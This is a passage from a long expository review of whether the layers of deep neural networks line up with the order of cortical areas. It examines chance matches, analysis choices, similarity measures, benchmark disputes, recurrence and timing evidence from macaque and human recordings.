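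In 2020, Jonathan Michaels and colleagues compared brain recordings from macaques grasping objects with a network that turned visual features of the objects into the muscle activity for the grasp. The network had three modules in sequence, modeled on a parietal area, a premotor area and the primary motor cortex. Each module had internal loops, so this was not a feedforward network. The researchers did not train the network on the recordings, but its activity resembled them, and the similarities among its modules paralleled those among the three brain areas. It also explained the recordings better than networks with other arrangements did.

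This is the best evidence here for an order that ends in motor cortex, but the researchers built that order into the network by choosing three modules to mirror three known areas. Ito and colleagues similarly chose three layers for three cortical systems. The modular design's better fit suggests that the arrangement is useful, but it doesn't show that a network with many unlabeled layers would develop the same order by itself.

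Researchers could test that with a network that learns to drive or to control a robot arm from camera images. They would record brain activity in people doing the same task and find the layer that best predicts each of the 360 parcels. The last layers might match motor cortex, with middle layers matching parietal and premotor areas, or they might match prefrontal and default-mode regions. Tests with image and language models can't distinguish these possibilities well, because neither kind of model has to produce a movement.

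## When can layer and brain orders match without shared processing?

Layer and brain orders can match by chance or because of how researchers set up the comparison. They can also match because a simple property, such as how much of an image a unit responds to, changes in the same direction in both systems. So even if the layers of a network that controls a robot arm lined up with the cortex from visual to motor areas, the reason for the match would still be unclear.

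### How often would the peaks agree by chance?

Ito and colleagues compared which of three layers sensory, logic and motor rules peaked in. If each kind of rule were equally likely to peak in any layer, independently of the others, all 27 possible outcomes (3 × 3 × 3) would be equally likely. Only one has sensory rules peaking in the first layer, logic rules in the second and motor rules in the third, so a random network would match the cortex 1 time in 27, or 3.7%. But the network's output is a finger press. If that alone makes motor rules peak in the last layer, only the other two peaks can vary and the probability rises to 1 in 9. If the pretraining exercises also make sensory rules peak in the first layer, as seems likely from their design, the probability is 1 in 3.

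The probability also depends on what counts as a match. The network's motor score had already reached its peak in the second layer, as had its logic score. If a match requires only that sensory rules peak no later than logic rules, and logic rules no later than motor rules, then 10 of the 27 outcomes qualify. The table gives the share of random outcomes that would match for different numbers of layers and kinds of rule.

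| What counts as a match | 3 kinds of rule, 3 layers | 3 kinds of rule, 10 layers | 6 kinds of rule, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, all peaks in different layers | 3.7% | 12% | 0.02% |
| Right order, peaks may share a layer | 37% | 22% | 0.5% |

With more layers, random peaks are less likely to share one, so the stricter match is more likely to happen by chance. Testing more kinds of rule is a much better safeguard against chance matches.

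Longer sequences can correlate strongly just because both change steadily. For example, if a property rises from 1 to 10 in steps of 1 across ten layers, and an unrelated property takes the squares of those values across ten groups of brain regions, their correlation is 0.97. A standard test would put the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance at less than 1 in 100,000. Many properties change steadily along a network or across the cortex, and any two of them will correlate strongly, with the expected sign about half the time.

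A coincidence between two steady trends can't be the whole explanation for the results in vision, because it would not explain why training reverses one of them. In the networks that Raugel and colleagues trained, the layer order was the reverse of the brain's before training and matched it afterward. The same direction also emerged in copies trained on quite different pictures.

### Choices that can create a match

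Before comparing a network with the cortex, researchers have to decide how many layers to use, how to group brain regions, which layer to pair with which region, and how to normalize the data. Suppose the chance of a match is 1 in 9 and researchers could reasonably have used any of five independent networks. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − (8/9)⁵, or 45%. This flexibility can matter even if nobody cheats, as long as researchers see only a failed match as a reason to try another design.

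The rule for pairing layers with brain regions can ignore their order. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) points out that Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behavior, uses only the best-matching layer for each region. A network could therefore score well even if its last layer best matched V1 and its first layer best matched the inferior temporal cortex.

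Researchers also define the hierarchy in different ways. Yang and colleagues note that some language studies compare a model's input with a single deeper layer, while others find the best layer for each region. Others reduce all the layers to a few dimensions or relate the best layer to distance from sensory cortex. A model could pass one of these tests and fail another, so positive results from different tests don't necessarily support the same claim.

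The choice of analysis can affect whether a trained or an untrained network appears to match V1 better. Several groups had reported that networks with random, untrained weights resemble V1 at least as closely as trained ones do. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, reexamined one such result using the same networks and the same scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. The study combined four ways of scaling the network's units, three measures of distance and three ways of normalizing the voxels. Some combinations are mathematically equivalent, which leaves 28 distinct analyses. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and the trained one in 9, while the other 14 were inconclusive.

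The untrained network's advantage came from a response profile that all the images had in common. To see how this works, suppose that every image evokes the same profile across V1's voxels, with a strength g that depends on the image's contrast. Each image also evokes its own pattern of length 1, at right angles to the profile and to every other image's pattern. The cosine between the responses to images i and j is then

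gᵢgⱼ / √((gᵢ² + 1)(gⱼ² + 1))

Two high-contrast images with g = 3 have a cosine of 0.9, and two faint images with g = 1 have a cosine of 0.5, although the images in each pair share no content. The similarity table reflects only contrast, so it will resemble the table of any network whose activity also grows with contrast. Subtracting the profile reduces all of these cosines to 0.

Leutenegger predicted that leaving the profile in would give the untrained network the same advantage in a second dataset, and it did for all eight people. On average, the untrained network's correlation with V1 was 0.116 higher than the trained network's. Removing the structure due to response strength changed the difference to −0.009. The study did not test layer order. But nearly every ordering of visual areas starts with V1, so a choice that changes which network fits V1 best could also change which layer fits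 it best.

Some analyses are better than others, so they shouldn't all count equally. Leutenegger recommends centering or normalizing the voxels' responses within each scanning session, which removes the shared profile. With that standard step, none of the 28 analyses of the second dataset favored the untrained network. Researchers can settle many disputed choices by working out what each choice does to the data instead of asking which one gives the expected order.

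### When the best layer is nearly a tie

Neighboring layers often predict a brain region almost equally well, so noise helps determine which one scores highest. If one layer's true prediction accuracy is 0.11 and another's is 0.10, and researchers measure the difference with a standard error of 0.02, they will pick the wrong layer 31% of the time. When a dozen layers are this close together, researchers learn little about the region from which layer scores highest.

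Random errors can make brain regions appear to follow the order of a network's layers. For example, every region might truly match layer 2 of a 12-layer network best. In V1, where the signal is strong, the analysis might find layer 2 in 90% of cases and otherwise pick a layer at random. Random picks average 6.5, so V1's average best layer would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6.5 = 2.45. In a frontal region with a weak signal, the analysis might find layer 2 in only 30% of cases, which would raise the average to 5.15. The best layer would then appear to get deeper from the back of the brain to the front, although the regions differ only in noise.

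Noise is a serious concern for studies that run from V1 to prefrontal cortex, because networks trained on images usually predict visual areas much better than frontal ones. This noise pulls a region's average preferred layer toward the middle of the network, so it can't explain why a region would reliably prefer layers near the end. Researchers could check whether the order holds when they compare only regions with similar signal quality.

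Yang and colleagues tested how stable each region's best layer was in their three-language study. They resampled the participants in each language 5,000 times, with replacement, and found the best layer each time. It matched the original in 92.1% of regions for English, 88.5% for Mandarin and 91.3% for French. But regions with a stable best layer in one language were no more likely to have one in another (r between 0.001 and 0.022).

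The high agreement within each language is weaker evidence than it appears. The new samples are drawn from the same people, so their averages center on the original ones. Everyone in a language group also heard the same recording, so resampling people doesn't remove effects specific to that text or narrator. A better check is to choose each region's layer using one set of people and stories, then test whether it is still the most accurate with another set. Reporting every layer's accuracy would also help, because readers could see whether the best layer is clearly more accurate than the others or only slightly.

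### Predicting a region from information a layer merely keeps

A layer can predict a brain region well even if it only passes on information that an earlier layer computed. More independent features also give the regression more predictors to combine when fitting brain activity. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Elmoznino and Bonner in which networks with higher-dimensional activity predicted visual cortex better in both macaques and humans. The relationship held after the researchers accounted for depth, number of units and type of training.

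High dimensionality could let a network predict brain activity well without closely resembling the brain. But it doesn't easily explain why the order of layers would match the order of brain regions. If the layer with the most dimensions predicted every region best, all regions would have the same best layer.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that regression is too flexible. The study compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. With regression, the best models predicted activity in almost every visual region at least as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2 models, which Meta trained on videos, predicted V1 about as well as they predicted later areas. Features are supposed to become more complex after V1, so a good model of V1 should predict later areas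 less well.

Untrained networks are a useful control because they have the same layers and connections as trained ones but have learned nothing. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in the human inferior temporal cortex than untrained ones did. Adjusting how heavily each feature counted to fit the brain data improved the match by a further 124%, so much of the final agreement came from this fitting.

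Leutenegger tested an even simpler control, predicting V1 responses from only each image's average brightness and average local contrast. The median correlation across voxels was 0.081, compared with 0.064 for the trained network using a comparable whole-image summary. When the analysis divided images into an 8 × 8 grid, brightness and contrast still predicted V1 better, with a correlation of 0.111 versus 0.088. This network was small and had been trained on tiny images, but brightness and contrast also outperformed the larger ImageNet-trained networks in the comparison. A match between V1 and an early layer may therefore depend mostly on simple image properties such as brightness and contrast.

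Untrained networks fall short of trained ones more clearly in matching the brain's order than in resembling individual areas. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016), an earlier version of the eight-layer network study by Cichy and colleagues, reports that an untrained network resembled V1 more closely than the trained one did. But the untrained network's layers showed no hierarchical relationship with V1 or two parietal areas, and a reversed one with the inferior temporal cortex. Raugel and colleagues also saw a reversed order before training. These results rule out architecture alone as the explanation for the order, but they do not show that the trained network and the brain carry out the same steps.

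### Properties that grow with depth

Each unit in a convolutional network responds to a limited part of the image, its receptive field. If every layer uses filters that are 3 pixels wide and moves them one pixel at a time, the receptive field in layer n is 2n + 1 pixels wide, so it grows from 3 pixels in the first layer to 21 in the tenth. Receptive fields in the visual cortex also get larger from V1 to later areas. The two orders could therefore match because of receptive field size alone, even if the units in a layer and the neurons in its matched area respond to different features.

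Receptive field size probably contributes to the match in order, since Nonaka and colleagues found a closer match in networks with wider filters in a late layer and in networks that ended with layers covering the whole image. But growing receptive fields seem neither sufficient nor necessary. Receptive fields also grow with depth in untrained convolutional networks, yet Cichy's untrained network lacked the brain's order. And the transformers that Raugel and colleagues trained followed the brain's order to some extent, although even their first layer can take in the whole image. A direct control would be a stack of filters that only averages brightness over larger and larger areas. If it matched the order of the visual areas as well as a trained network did, the trained network's other features would add little evidence of shared processing.

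Correlations among stimulus features create a similar problem. In photographs, an object's shape usually goes together with a certain texture, color and background, so a late layer that distinguishes animals by their fur could match a brain region that distinguishes them by their shape. Training a network to classify objects strengthens the features that separate the categories, so fur texture can become more prominent in later layers. Later visual areas also distinguish categories more clearly than early ones do. The layer and brain orders would then match even though the network and the brain rely on different features.

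In an experiment that Bowers and colleagues describe, Marin Dujmović and coworkers deliberately created such a shortcut by adding a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, at a position that indicated the object's category. In one version, they placed the patches so that the distances between those for different categories corresponded to the distances between the categories' activity patterns in the macaque inferior temporal cortex. The network learned to classify images by patch position, yet its similarity table matched the macaque's about as well as those of networks trained on ordinary photographs. Regression scores also rose sharply when the test images contained patches, but the patches' positions did not affect those scores.

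The patches prove that a good score is possible without a shared way of recognizing objects. But because researchers designed them to fit the brain data, they don't show how much of the agreement in ordinary studies comes from shortcuts. Researchers could test this with pictures in which the cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's texture. People generally call that picture a cat, while many image networks label it an elephant. If a layer and a brain region still gave similar patterns across many such pictures, the match could not come from the layer using texture where the brain region uses shape.

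### Different measures can pick different layers

Suppose a brain region has two voxels, and its patterns for four conditions form a square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). One layer has the same patterns, but with the second unit's values divided by ten. Another layer has the same first three patterns as the region, but its fourth is (0.8, 0.8). The table compares each layer with the region in two ways.

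| | Correlation between predicted and actual voxel activity | Correlation between the two tables of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with one feature shrunk | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Layer with one pattern moved | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The regression scores the first layer higher because it can multiply the shrunken feature by ten. A comparison of distances can't rescale individual features, so it scores the second layer much higher. Regression measures whether the information is present, while the distances also depend on how prominent each feature is, so neither measure is wrong. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, classifies them by the changes that leave their scores unaffected, such as rotating the patterns, rescaling them or applying any reversible linear transformation.

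Similarity measures conflict just as clearly on real data. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared networks trained on tasks with two sets of recordings from monkeys. The choice of measure affected which networks scored as most similar to the recordings, and whether the networks came closer to them than two baselines made by altering the recordings. What counted as a good score also varied with the measure and the dataset, so a score of 0.8 might be good in one study but not in another.

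Leutenegger also found that the choice of measure could reverse the effect of training. In four of six standard image-recognition networks, the untrained version matched V1 better in one analysis and the trained version matched it better in another, with clear differences both times. Results also depend on the dataset. Bowers and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.42 between networks' scores on the two V1 tests that Brain-Score used at the time. One network scored 0.783 on the first test, ranking in the top 10, and 0.245 on the second, ranking below 110th. Brain-Score takes a simple average of such scores, but Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) write in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* that the way a benchmark combines them can change its conclusions.

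The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* argues that many popular similarity measures are closely related, and some essentially identical, even though researchers treat them as separate. If so, the field is less chaotic than a long list of measures suggests. But agreement between two related measures then adds little evidence, less than agreement between a regression and a comparison of distances. According to *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), it is an open question which measures reliably capture differences that matter for behavior.

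### The dispute over benchmarks

Bowers and colleagues combine several of these problems in an article that drew 29 published commentaries. They object mainly to experiments that show a network and a brain many varied images and report a single overall score. They note that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in entirely different ways. They want researchers to change one property at a time, such as an object's texture, and test whether the network and people respond in the same way. Such a test is severe if a model with the wrong mechanism would probably fail it.

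Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam also question whether the order of layers holds up in new data. They scanned people with a more powerful design and compared the results with a wide range of networks. For familiar objects, early layers closely resembled V1, but later layers did not match later visual areas. For unfamiliar objects, no layer matched any region well. Many other groups did find the expected order, which suggests that it depends on the images or the design of the scans. Anyone making a general claim about visual cortex needs to explain why the results differ.

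In their reply, *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that the critics dispute the leading models without offering better ones. They argue that the field needs models that can take any image as input and a shared, public way to evaluate them, and they describe plans to add further comparisons to Brain-Score. Public benchmarks address one of the problems above, because researchers have less freedom to choose an analysis that gives the result they expect when everyone uses the same data and scoring rule. But a public benchmark can contain a shortcut as easily as a private test can, and every model that exploits it will score well.

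In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, another of the commentaries, Golan, Taylor and colleagues agree that a good model should account for both natural conditions and controlled experiments. They regard networks as a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network doesn't count against networks in general. Doerig and colleagues had similarly argued that failures guide researchers toward better models. They point out that a theory needs additional assumptions to make predictions, so when a prediction fails, the fault may lie with any of those assumptions.

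That is a reasonable defense of using networks to study the brain, but a weaker defense of the claim that a network's layers follow the order of cortical areas, because that claim is specific enough to be wrong. If researchers can blame every failed match on the scanner, the similarity measure or the choice of network, while counting every successful match as support, no result could count against the claim. They therefore need to say beforehand which assumptions they will defend and which outcome would change their minds.

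### Designing a fair test

Suppose researchers train a network on 30 tasks that involve responding to pictures and sounds with button presses, and scan people doing the same tasks. Before looking at the scans, they would publish the number of layers, the similarity measure, the normalization and the layer they expect to match each of the 360 brain parcels. Such a record is valuable because it lets readers learn about failed predictions that an ordinary paper might omit. Leutenegger, for example, lists 88 predictions with rules for judging them and reports that 24 failed. That record is still limited, because nobody registered the original plan publicly and many of the later rules came after earlier results.

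They would do the same for three rival orders that place motor cortex in different positions: the path from sensation to movement, gradient 1, and distance from V1. They would score all three on the same data, along with a fourth order based only on each parcel's signal quality. If an order beats chance but not the signal-quality order, its match is little evidence of shared processing.

The test also needs controls that should fail it. Ten layers can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the real order should match the brain better than nearly all the others. This is easy to pass because neighboring layers resemble one another, as neighboring parcels do, so most smooth progressions will beat a shuffled one. Untrained networks are a harder control because they keep the smooth progression from layer to layer. A network trained on the same inputs with randomly assigned answers would be harder still,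 since it has learned something but not the tasks. If both of these networks matched the cortex as well as the network trained on the tasks, learning the tasks would not explain the match.

Researchers should choose each brain parcel's best-matching layer using some of the people and tasks, then test that choice on the others to see whether the match holds beyond one group of people and one set of stimuli. In their statistical tests, they should treat people, not retrained networks, as the independent observations.

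### Comparing models with other brains

Three recent proposals set a stricter standard based on how closely one brain resembles another. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should be as similar to a brain as two brains are to each other. They recommend combining complementary measures because a regression and a similarity table can detect different similarities. This standard provides a reference point for a model's score, but a model can meet it too easily when the comparison uses a flexible regression, as the results of Höfling and colleagues show.

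Thobani and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, address that weakness by using comparisons between animals to decide how flexible the method should be. A method is too strict if it can't map one animal's activity onto the same area in another animal, and too loose if it can map almost any area onto any other. Researchers would choose a method using brain data alone before applying it to models.

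Höfling and colleagues instead look at how a region relates to all the other regions. They compare one person's activity in a region such as V1 with activity in every visual region of another person's brain. The resulting list of similarity scores is the region's alignment pattern. A layer that truly resembles V1 should have a similar alignment pattern, and the correlation between the two patterns measures how well they match.

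For example, suppose that V1 in one brain has scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex in another. A layer with scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 has nearly the same pattern (r above 0.99). A layer with scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.6 matches all four areas about equally, and its pattern has a correlation of −0.24 with V1's. An ordinary benchmark for V1 would rate the two layers equally because both score 0.6 with V1.

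The patterns were very consistent from person to person, and for several regions they also resembled the pattern of nerve fiber connections in a separate group of 1,065 people. No model reproduced them as well as another person's brain did. Models with nearly identical scores for a region often had different patterns, and some of the highest-scoring models, including the V-JEPA models, reproduced the brain's patterns poorly. The test covers only visual regions, so it can't show where motor cortex would fall in the order of a network's layers. Extending it to the whole cortex would be a good way to test whether the layer and brain orders match, because each layer would have to resemble its matching region closely and distant regions only a little.

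### Disrupting layers and regions

A model that passes all these tests could still produce the same patterns through different processing, so researchers also need to disrupt both the model and the brain and compare the errors. In the network, they could remove the part of a layer's activity that codes a rule. In people, they could use transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic pulse to briefly disrupt activity in a small patch of cortex near the skull.

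In the task of Ito and colleagues, removing the logic rule from the second layer might make the network confuse BOTH with EITHER while still using the correct hand. If association cortex does the same processing, disrupting the matching frontal or parietal area should lead people to make that mistake more often than other mistakes. Disrupting a motor area should instead affect the choice of finger. Researchers would compare the errors caused by disrupting each layer with those caused by disrupting each region, and the matched pairs should have the most similar errors.

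Varying the timing of the pulse could test the order of processing. If visual areas process the stimulus first and then pass on the result, a pulse there should cause errors soon after the stimulus appears and have little effect later. A pulse over motor cortex should matter mainly just before the response. If disrupting a visual area still caused errors late in the trial, the cortex would not be going through its stages only once, as a feedforward network does.

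## Can a one-way stack of layers represent a cortex with feedback and parallel routes?

Each layer of a feedforward network computes once and passes the result on, so its depth is its position in the sequence. Cortical areas have no such simple position, because signals return to areas they have already passed through, skip others, and can leave the cortex on their way to the muscles.

### Connections that a stack leaves out

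Most connections between cortical areas run in both directions, and neurons within an area also form loops, as van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) explain in *Going in circles is the way forward*. The two directions seem to have different effects. *Neuronal Sequence Models for Bayesian Online Inference* describes forward connections in the visual system as fast and excitatory, and feedback as slower and modulatory, meaning it adjusts responses more than it starts them. Oh and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in macaques, where most of the forward connections they estimated increased activity in the receiving area, while feedback connections were more evenly split between increasing and suppressing it. But feedback can still be quick. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* cites delays as short as 10 milliseconds between an area and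 the one below it.

Other connections skip areas. The model of the visual areas in Liao and Poggio's *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) includes direct links from V1 to V4 and from V2 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Signals also loop through structures beneath the cortex. According to *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks* (Lee, Baracco and colleagues, 2026), every cortical area, high or low, sends signals to subcortical regions such as the thalamus and brainstem, and also receives subcortical input. Memory may depend on such loops. McNaughton and Vann (2022), in *Construction of complex memories via parallel distributed cortical-subcortical iterative integration*, propose that signals circulate repeatedly between the hippocampus, the hypothalamus and the cortex, strengthening the wanted associations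 each time.

The shortest route from seeing to moving bypasses the cortex. Cells in the eye connect to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that connects directly to the nerve centers that control the eye muscles.

With so many routes, an area has no single depth. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte define computational depth as the longest path from input to output, counted in successive connections and nonlinear steps. If signals can travel from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT, or straight from V2 to IT, then IT is three connections from V1 by the first route and two by the second. A signal that returns once from V4 to V2, then passes through V4 again to IT, crosses five connections. With loops, the longest path depends on how long the system runs.

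### The shallow brain hypothesis

In 2023 Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru proposed the shallow brain hypothesis, which holds that fast cognitive and motor functions may rely mainly on short paths between the cortex and subcortical regions. The hypothesis still allows for a cortical hierarchy. According to the University of Amsterdam's *a new theory sheds light on the shallow structure of the brain* (2023), fast shallow processing and slow deep processing exist side by side, and the shallow paths offer shortcuts to decisions that would otherwise take too long. If this is right, V1 could be only a few steps from both the eye and movement, which would place it near both ends of a sensory-to-motor order.

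Lee and colleagues, including Suzuki and Pennartz, write that nobody had yet proven the hypothesis by experiment or computation. They modeled a task in which a bar on a screen indicates whether to look at the brighter of two squares (a prosaccade) or the dimmer one (an antisaccade). A deep "cortical" network recognizes the bar and compares the squares, while a "subcortical" network with one hidden layer responds only to the squares' brightness. On antisaccade trials, the cortical network suppresses the subcortical one.

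The model took 189 milliseconds on average for prosaccades and 241 for antisaccades, close to the 179 and 231 in an earlier experiment. In a second version, with a different kind of cortical network, the subcortical network drove most choices when the comparison was easy, and the cortical network drove most when it was hard.

The model shows that two parallel routes can produce the delay, but the researchers built in the suppression that causes much of it. A single stack that needed extra steps to reverse a choice would also be slower on antisaccade trials. The lesion studies that Lee and colleagues cite are better evidence, because they found that macaques need the relevant cortical areas for antisaccades but not for prosaccades. The university describes the two kinds of processing as not interfering with each other, but the model succeeds on antisaccade trials only because one interferes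 with the other.

Artificial networks already have shortcuts in the form of skip connections, but Lee and colleagues argue that these carry information past layers within one hierarchy, whereas their two routes are separate systems that compete and meet only at the motor output. That difference is real, but a feedforward network can also have two branches, so parallel routes are an objection to numbering all the stages in a single line, not to feedforward models in general. The hypothesis also rests mostly on anatomy, which shows that the short paths exist but not how much of everyday behavior depends on them. *Imagination vs. routines*, which applies the idea to art and tradition, relies on the same anatomical argument.

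### Turning a loop into layers

Feedback is a more basic problem because it lets an area work on the same input more than once. Even so, any recurrent network that runs for a limited number of steps can be "unrolled" into an equivalent feedforward network.

Suppose area A has three units that respond to three points along a line, and area B has one unit that detects the line. Something hides the middle point, so the input x is (1, 0, 1). At each step t, B sends half its activity back to every unit in A:

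Aₜ = max(0, x + ½Bₜ₋₁)  Bₜ = max(0, total of Aₜ − 1)

B starts at 0. Unrolling the network means copying both areas for each step and treating every copy as a layer.

| Layer after unrolling | Area and step | Line with a hidden middle: (1, 0, 1) | Single point: (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, step 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | B, step 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A, step 2 | (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
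| 4 | B, step 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

Feedback fills in the interrupted line's missing point at step 2. The single point doesn't activate B, so nothing changes. In the unrolled version, the feedback from B to A becomes an ordinary forward connection from layer 2 to layer 3. The weights from layer 1 to layer 2 are the same as those from layer 3 to layer 4 because both represent the same physical connections. The input also needs a skip connection to layer 3.

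The two versions produce identical numbers, but the four layers correspond to only two areas. Layer 3 represents area A a moment later. If a researcher looked for each area's best-matching layer, A might match layer 3 and B might match layer 2, which would put the areas in the wrong order.

Liao and Poggio applied the same reasoning to ResNets, image-recognition networks in which each block of layers adds its result to what it received:

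hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + K(hₜ₋₁)

If every block uses the same transformation K, the stack is equivalent to one recurrent layer run repeatedly. In tests on small photographs, ResNets with shared weights kept most of their accuracy despite far fewer weights to learn. Liao and Poggio suggest that very deep networks work well because they approximate the recurrent processing that recognition requires.

Their timing argument also counts against matching each layer to its own area. The largest ResNets at the time had 1,202 layers, while the visual path to IT has about half a dozen areas. Signals take roughly 10 milliseconds to get from one area to the next, so 1,202 areas in a row would need about 12 seconds. In monkeys, IT carries useful information about an object after about a tenth of a second.

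The equivalence between a recurrent network and its unrolled feedforward version has limits. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that the unrolled version may need more neurons and connections than a brain could hold. A recurrent network can also vary its depth from one image to the next. They describe one that stops when its uncertainty falls below a set threshold, so it takes more steps on hard images than on easy ones. With different thresholds, it could roughly match the accuracy of three feedforward networks of different sizes while using the same average amount of computation.

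### Harder images take longer

Kar et al. (2019) looked for images of objects that the brain might recognize in this slower way. They showed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object to 88 people and two monkeys. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose which of two objects it had contained. They gave the same problems to AlexNet, an eight-layer network. They then identified 266 "challenge" images, on which the monkeys did much better than AlexNet, and 149 "control" images, on which the monkeys and AlexNet did about equally well.

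They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT and trained decoders to identify the object from each 10-millisecond window of activity. For every image, they noted when the decoder first became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. IT began responding to both sets at almost the same time, so a late start does not explain the delay. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds after the researchers equalized brightness, contrast and other simple properties, and 28 when the monkeys viewed the images without doing the task.

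AlexNet's late layer accounted for 44% of the explainable variance in IT activity between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but for less than 20% after 150 milliseconds. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late activity better, by about 6 percentage points. CORnet, a small recurrent network, also predicted it better. Its first passes best matched early IT activity, and its later passes best matched late activity. We would expect these results if extra layers can substitute for extra processing time.

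The delay alone doesn't prove that signals loop, because a longer one-way route would also take more time. Kar et al. estimate that 30 milliseconds is enough for at least two more processing stages. They leave open whether the loops lie within IT, between visual areas, or through prefrontal or subcortical regions.

Switching off a region is a more direct test. *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections* describes an experiment in which Kar and James DiCarlo inactivated parts of monkeys' ventrolateral prefrontal cortex during object recognition. Performance fell on images that IT solves late but hardly changed on those it solves early. If the inactivation had only made it harder to choose an answer, performance should have fallen on both sets. Recordings in *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual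 cortex* suggest how this region might help. Many V4 neurons responded twice to a shape, and the second response, which came after the prefrontal response began, distinguished partly hidden shapes better than the first.

Feedback may not be limited to difficult images. *Recurrent connectivity supports higher-level visual and semantic object representations in the brain* reports recurrent activity in people viewing ordinary, unobstructed objects, with more feedback in those who responded more slowly. But *Lateral and Medial Ventral Occipitotemporal Regions Interact During the Recognition of Images* reports that recognizing an object as it emerged from noise changed the forward connections from V1 to two parallel regions but not the feedback to V1. According to that paper, feedback might have been present all along without changing at the moment of recognition.

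### Adding loops to a model is not enough

If the brain needs recurrence, we might expect recurrent networks to behave more like people. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) compared 15 networks with 218 people on images with clutter, hidden parts and other obstacles. In half the trials for people, a patterned image immediately followed the object, which disrupts recurrent processing. The pattern reduced accuracy on the hard images but not on the easy ones, so the task probably depended on recurrence in people.

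In the networks, though, size predicted accuracy (r = 0.69), and recurrence made no significant difference after accounting for size. The most accurate network was the feedforward VGG-16. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones were worse at reproducing the confusions people make between objects. Unrolling makes the accuracy result less surprising, because a large enough feedforward network can do what a small recurrent one does. The result still counts against the assumption that adding loops automatically makes a model more like the brain.

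The gap between feedforward networks and the brain is larger for videos. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) recorded from 131 sites in monkeys' IT during 300-millisecond videos. Feedforward networks predicted early activity reasonably well but did much worse between 480 and 570 milliseconds. Simple recurrent networks were no better, and networks trained on videos were slightly better. When the researchers replaced the objects with random pixels that moved in the same way, decoders trained on the ordinary videos could still read the direction of motion from IT activity, but not from any of the networks, including the recurrent ones.

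### One region can match several layers

In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) found evidence that different layers can correspond to different moments of activity within a single brain region. They recorded from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques viewing 1,000 photographs. For each moment, they tested whether adding earlier V4 activity improved predictions of IT activity based on IT's own earlier activity.

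V4 activity predicted later IT activity in two waves. Activity in V4 at 46 milliseconds predicted activity in IT at 74, and V4 activity at 80 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 120. Researchers usually treat this whole period as a single forward pass. The IT patterns predicted in the early wave most resembled early layers of an 18-layer ResNet, while those in the late wave resembled later layers. IT thus matched different depths less than 50 milliseconds apart, which is hard to reconcile with assigning it one layer. The predictions are correlations, so they don't establish that V4 caused either wave.

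The order of the patterns also carried information. A decoder that used IT's average activity identified the object category 24.6% of the time. A recurrent decoder that received 20 successive time windows reached 42.5%, but only 30% when the researchers shuffled the windows during training. Averaging discards this information, which other brain regions may or may not use.

Functional MRI does this averaging automatically. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 to 5 seconds as the typical range of intervals between brain images in its simulations. Both waves would fit into one such interval many times over. In the example with the hidden point, averaging area A's two steps gives (1.25, 0.25, 1.25), which matches no layer's pattern. The average would be the same if the steps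 had happened in reverse order.

How long an area stays in each state then affects which layer it seems to match. If V1 spent 50 milliseconds in a pattern like an early layer's and the next 200 in a pattern like a late layer's, the late pattern would make up four-fifths of the average. This could help explain why Sexton and Love found that V1 activity worked best when they fed it into a late layer. The problem is greater in Ito and Murray's study, because the tasks ran for 30 seconds at a time and each region's pattern combines many rounds of seeing, deciding and responding. Such data can show that regions differ in what they represent on average, but not that one region's representation develops from another's. Recordings with finer timing, like those in which deeper layers of DINOv3 matched later brain activity, can provide more direct evidence of the sequence.

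### Depth is also loose in artificial networks

The comparing network from the two-light example has two hidden layers but needs only one. The output units can compute a₁ + a₂ and 1 − a₁ − a₂ directly from the first hidden layer, and the larger value still gives the correct button. We could also add a hundred layers that just copy a₁ and a₂ without changing the output, since neither value is ever negative. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a task requires.

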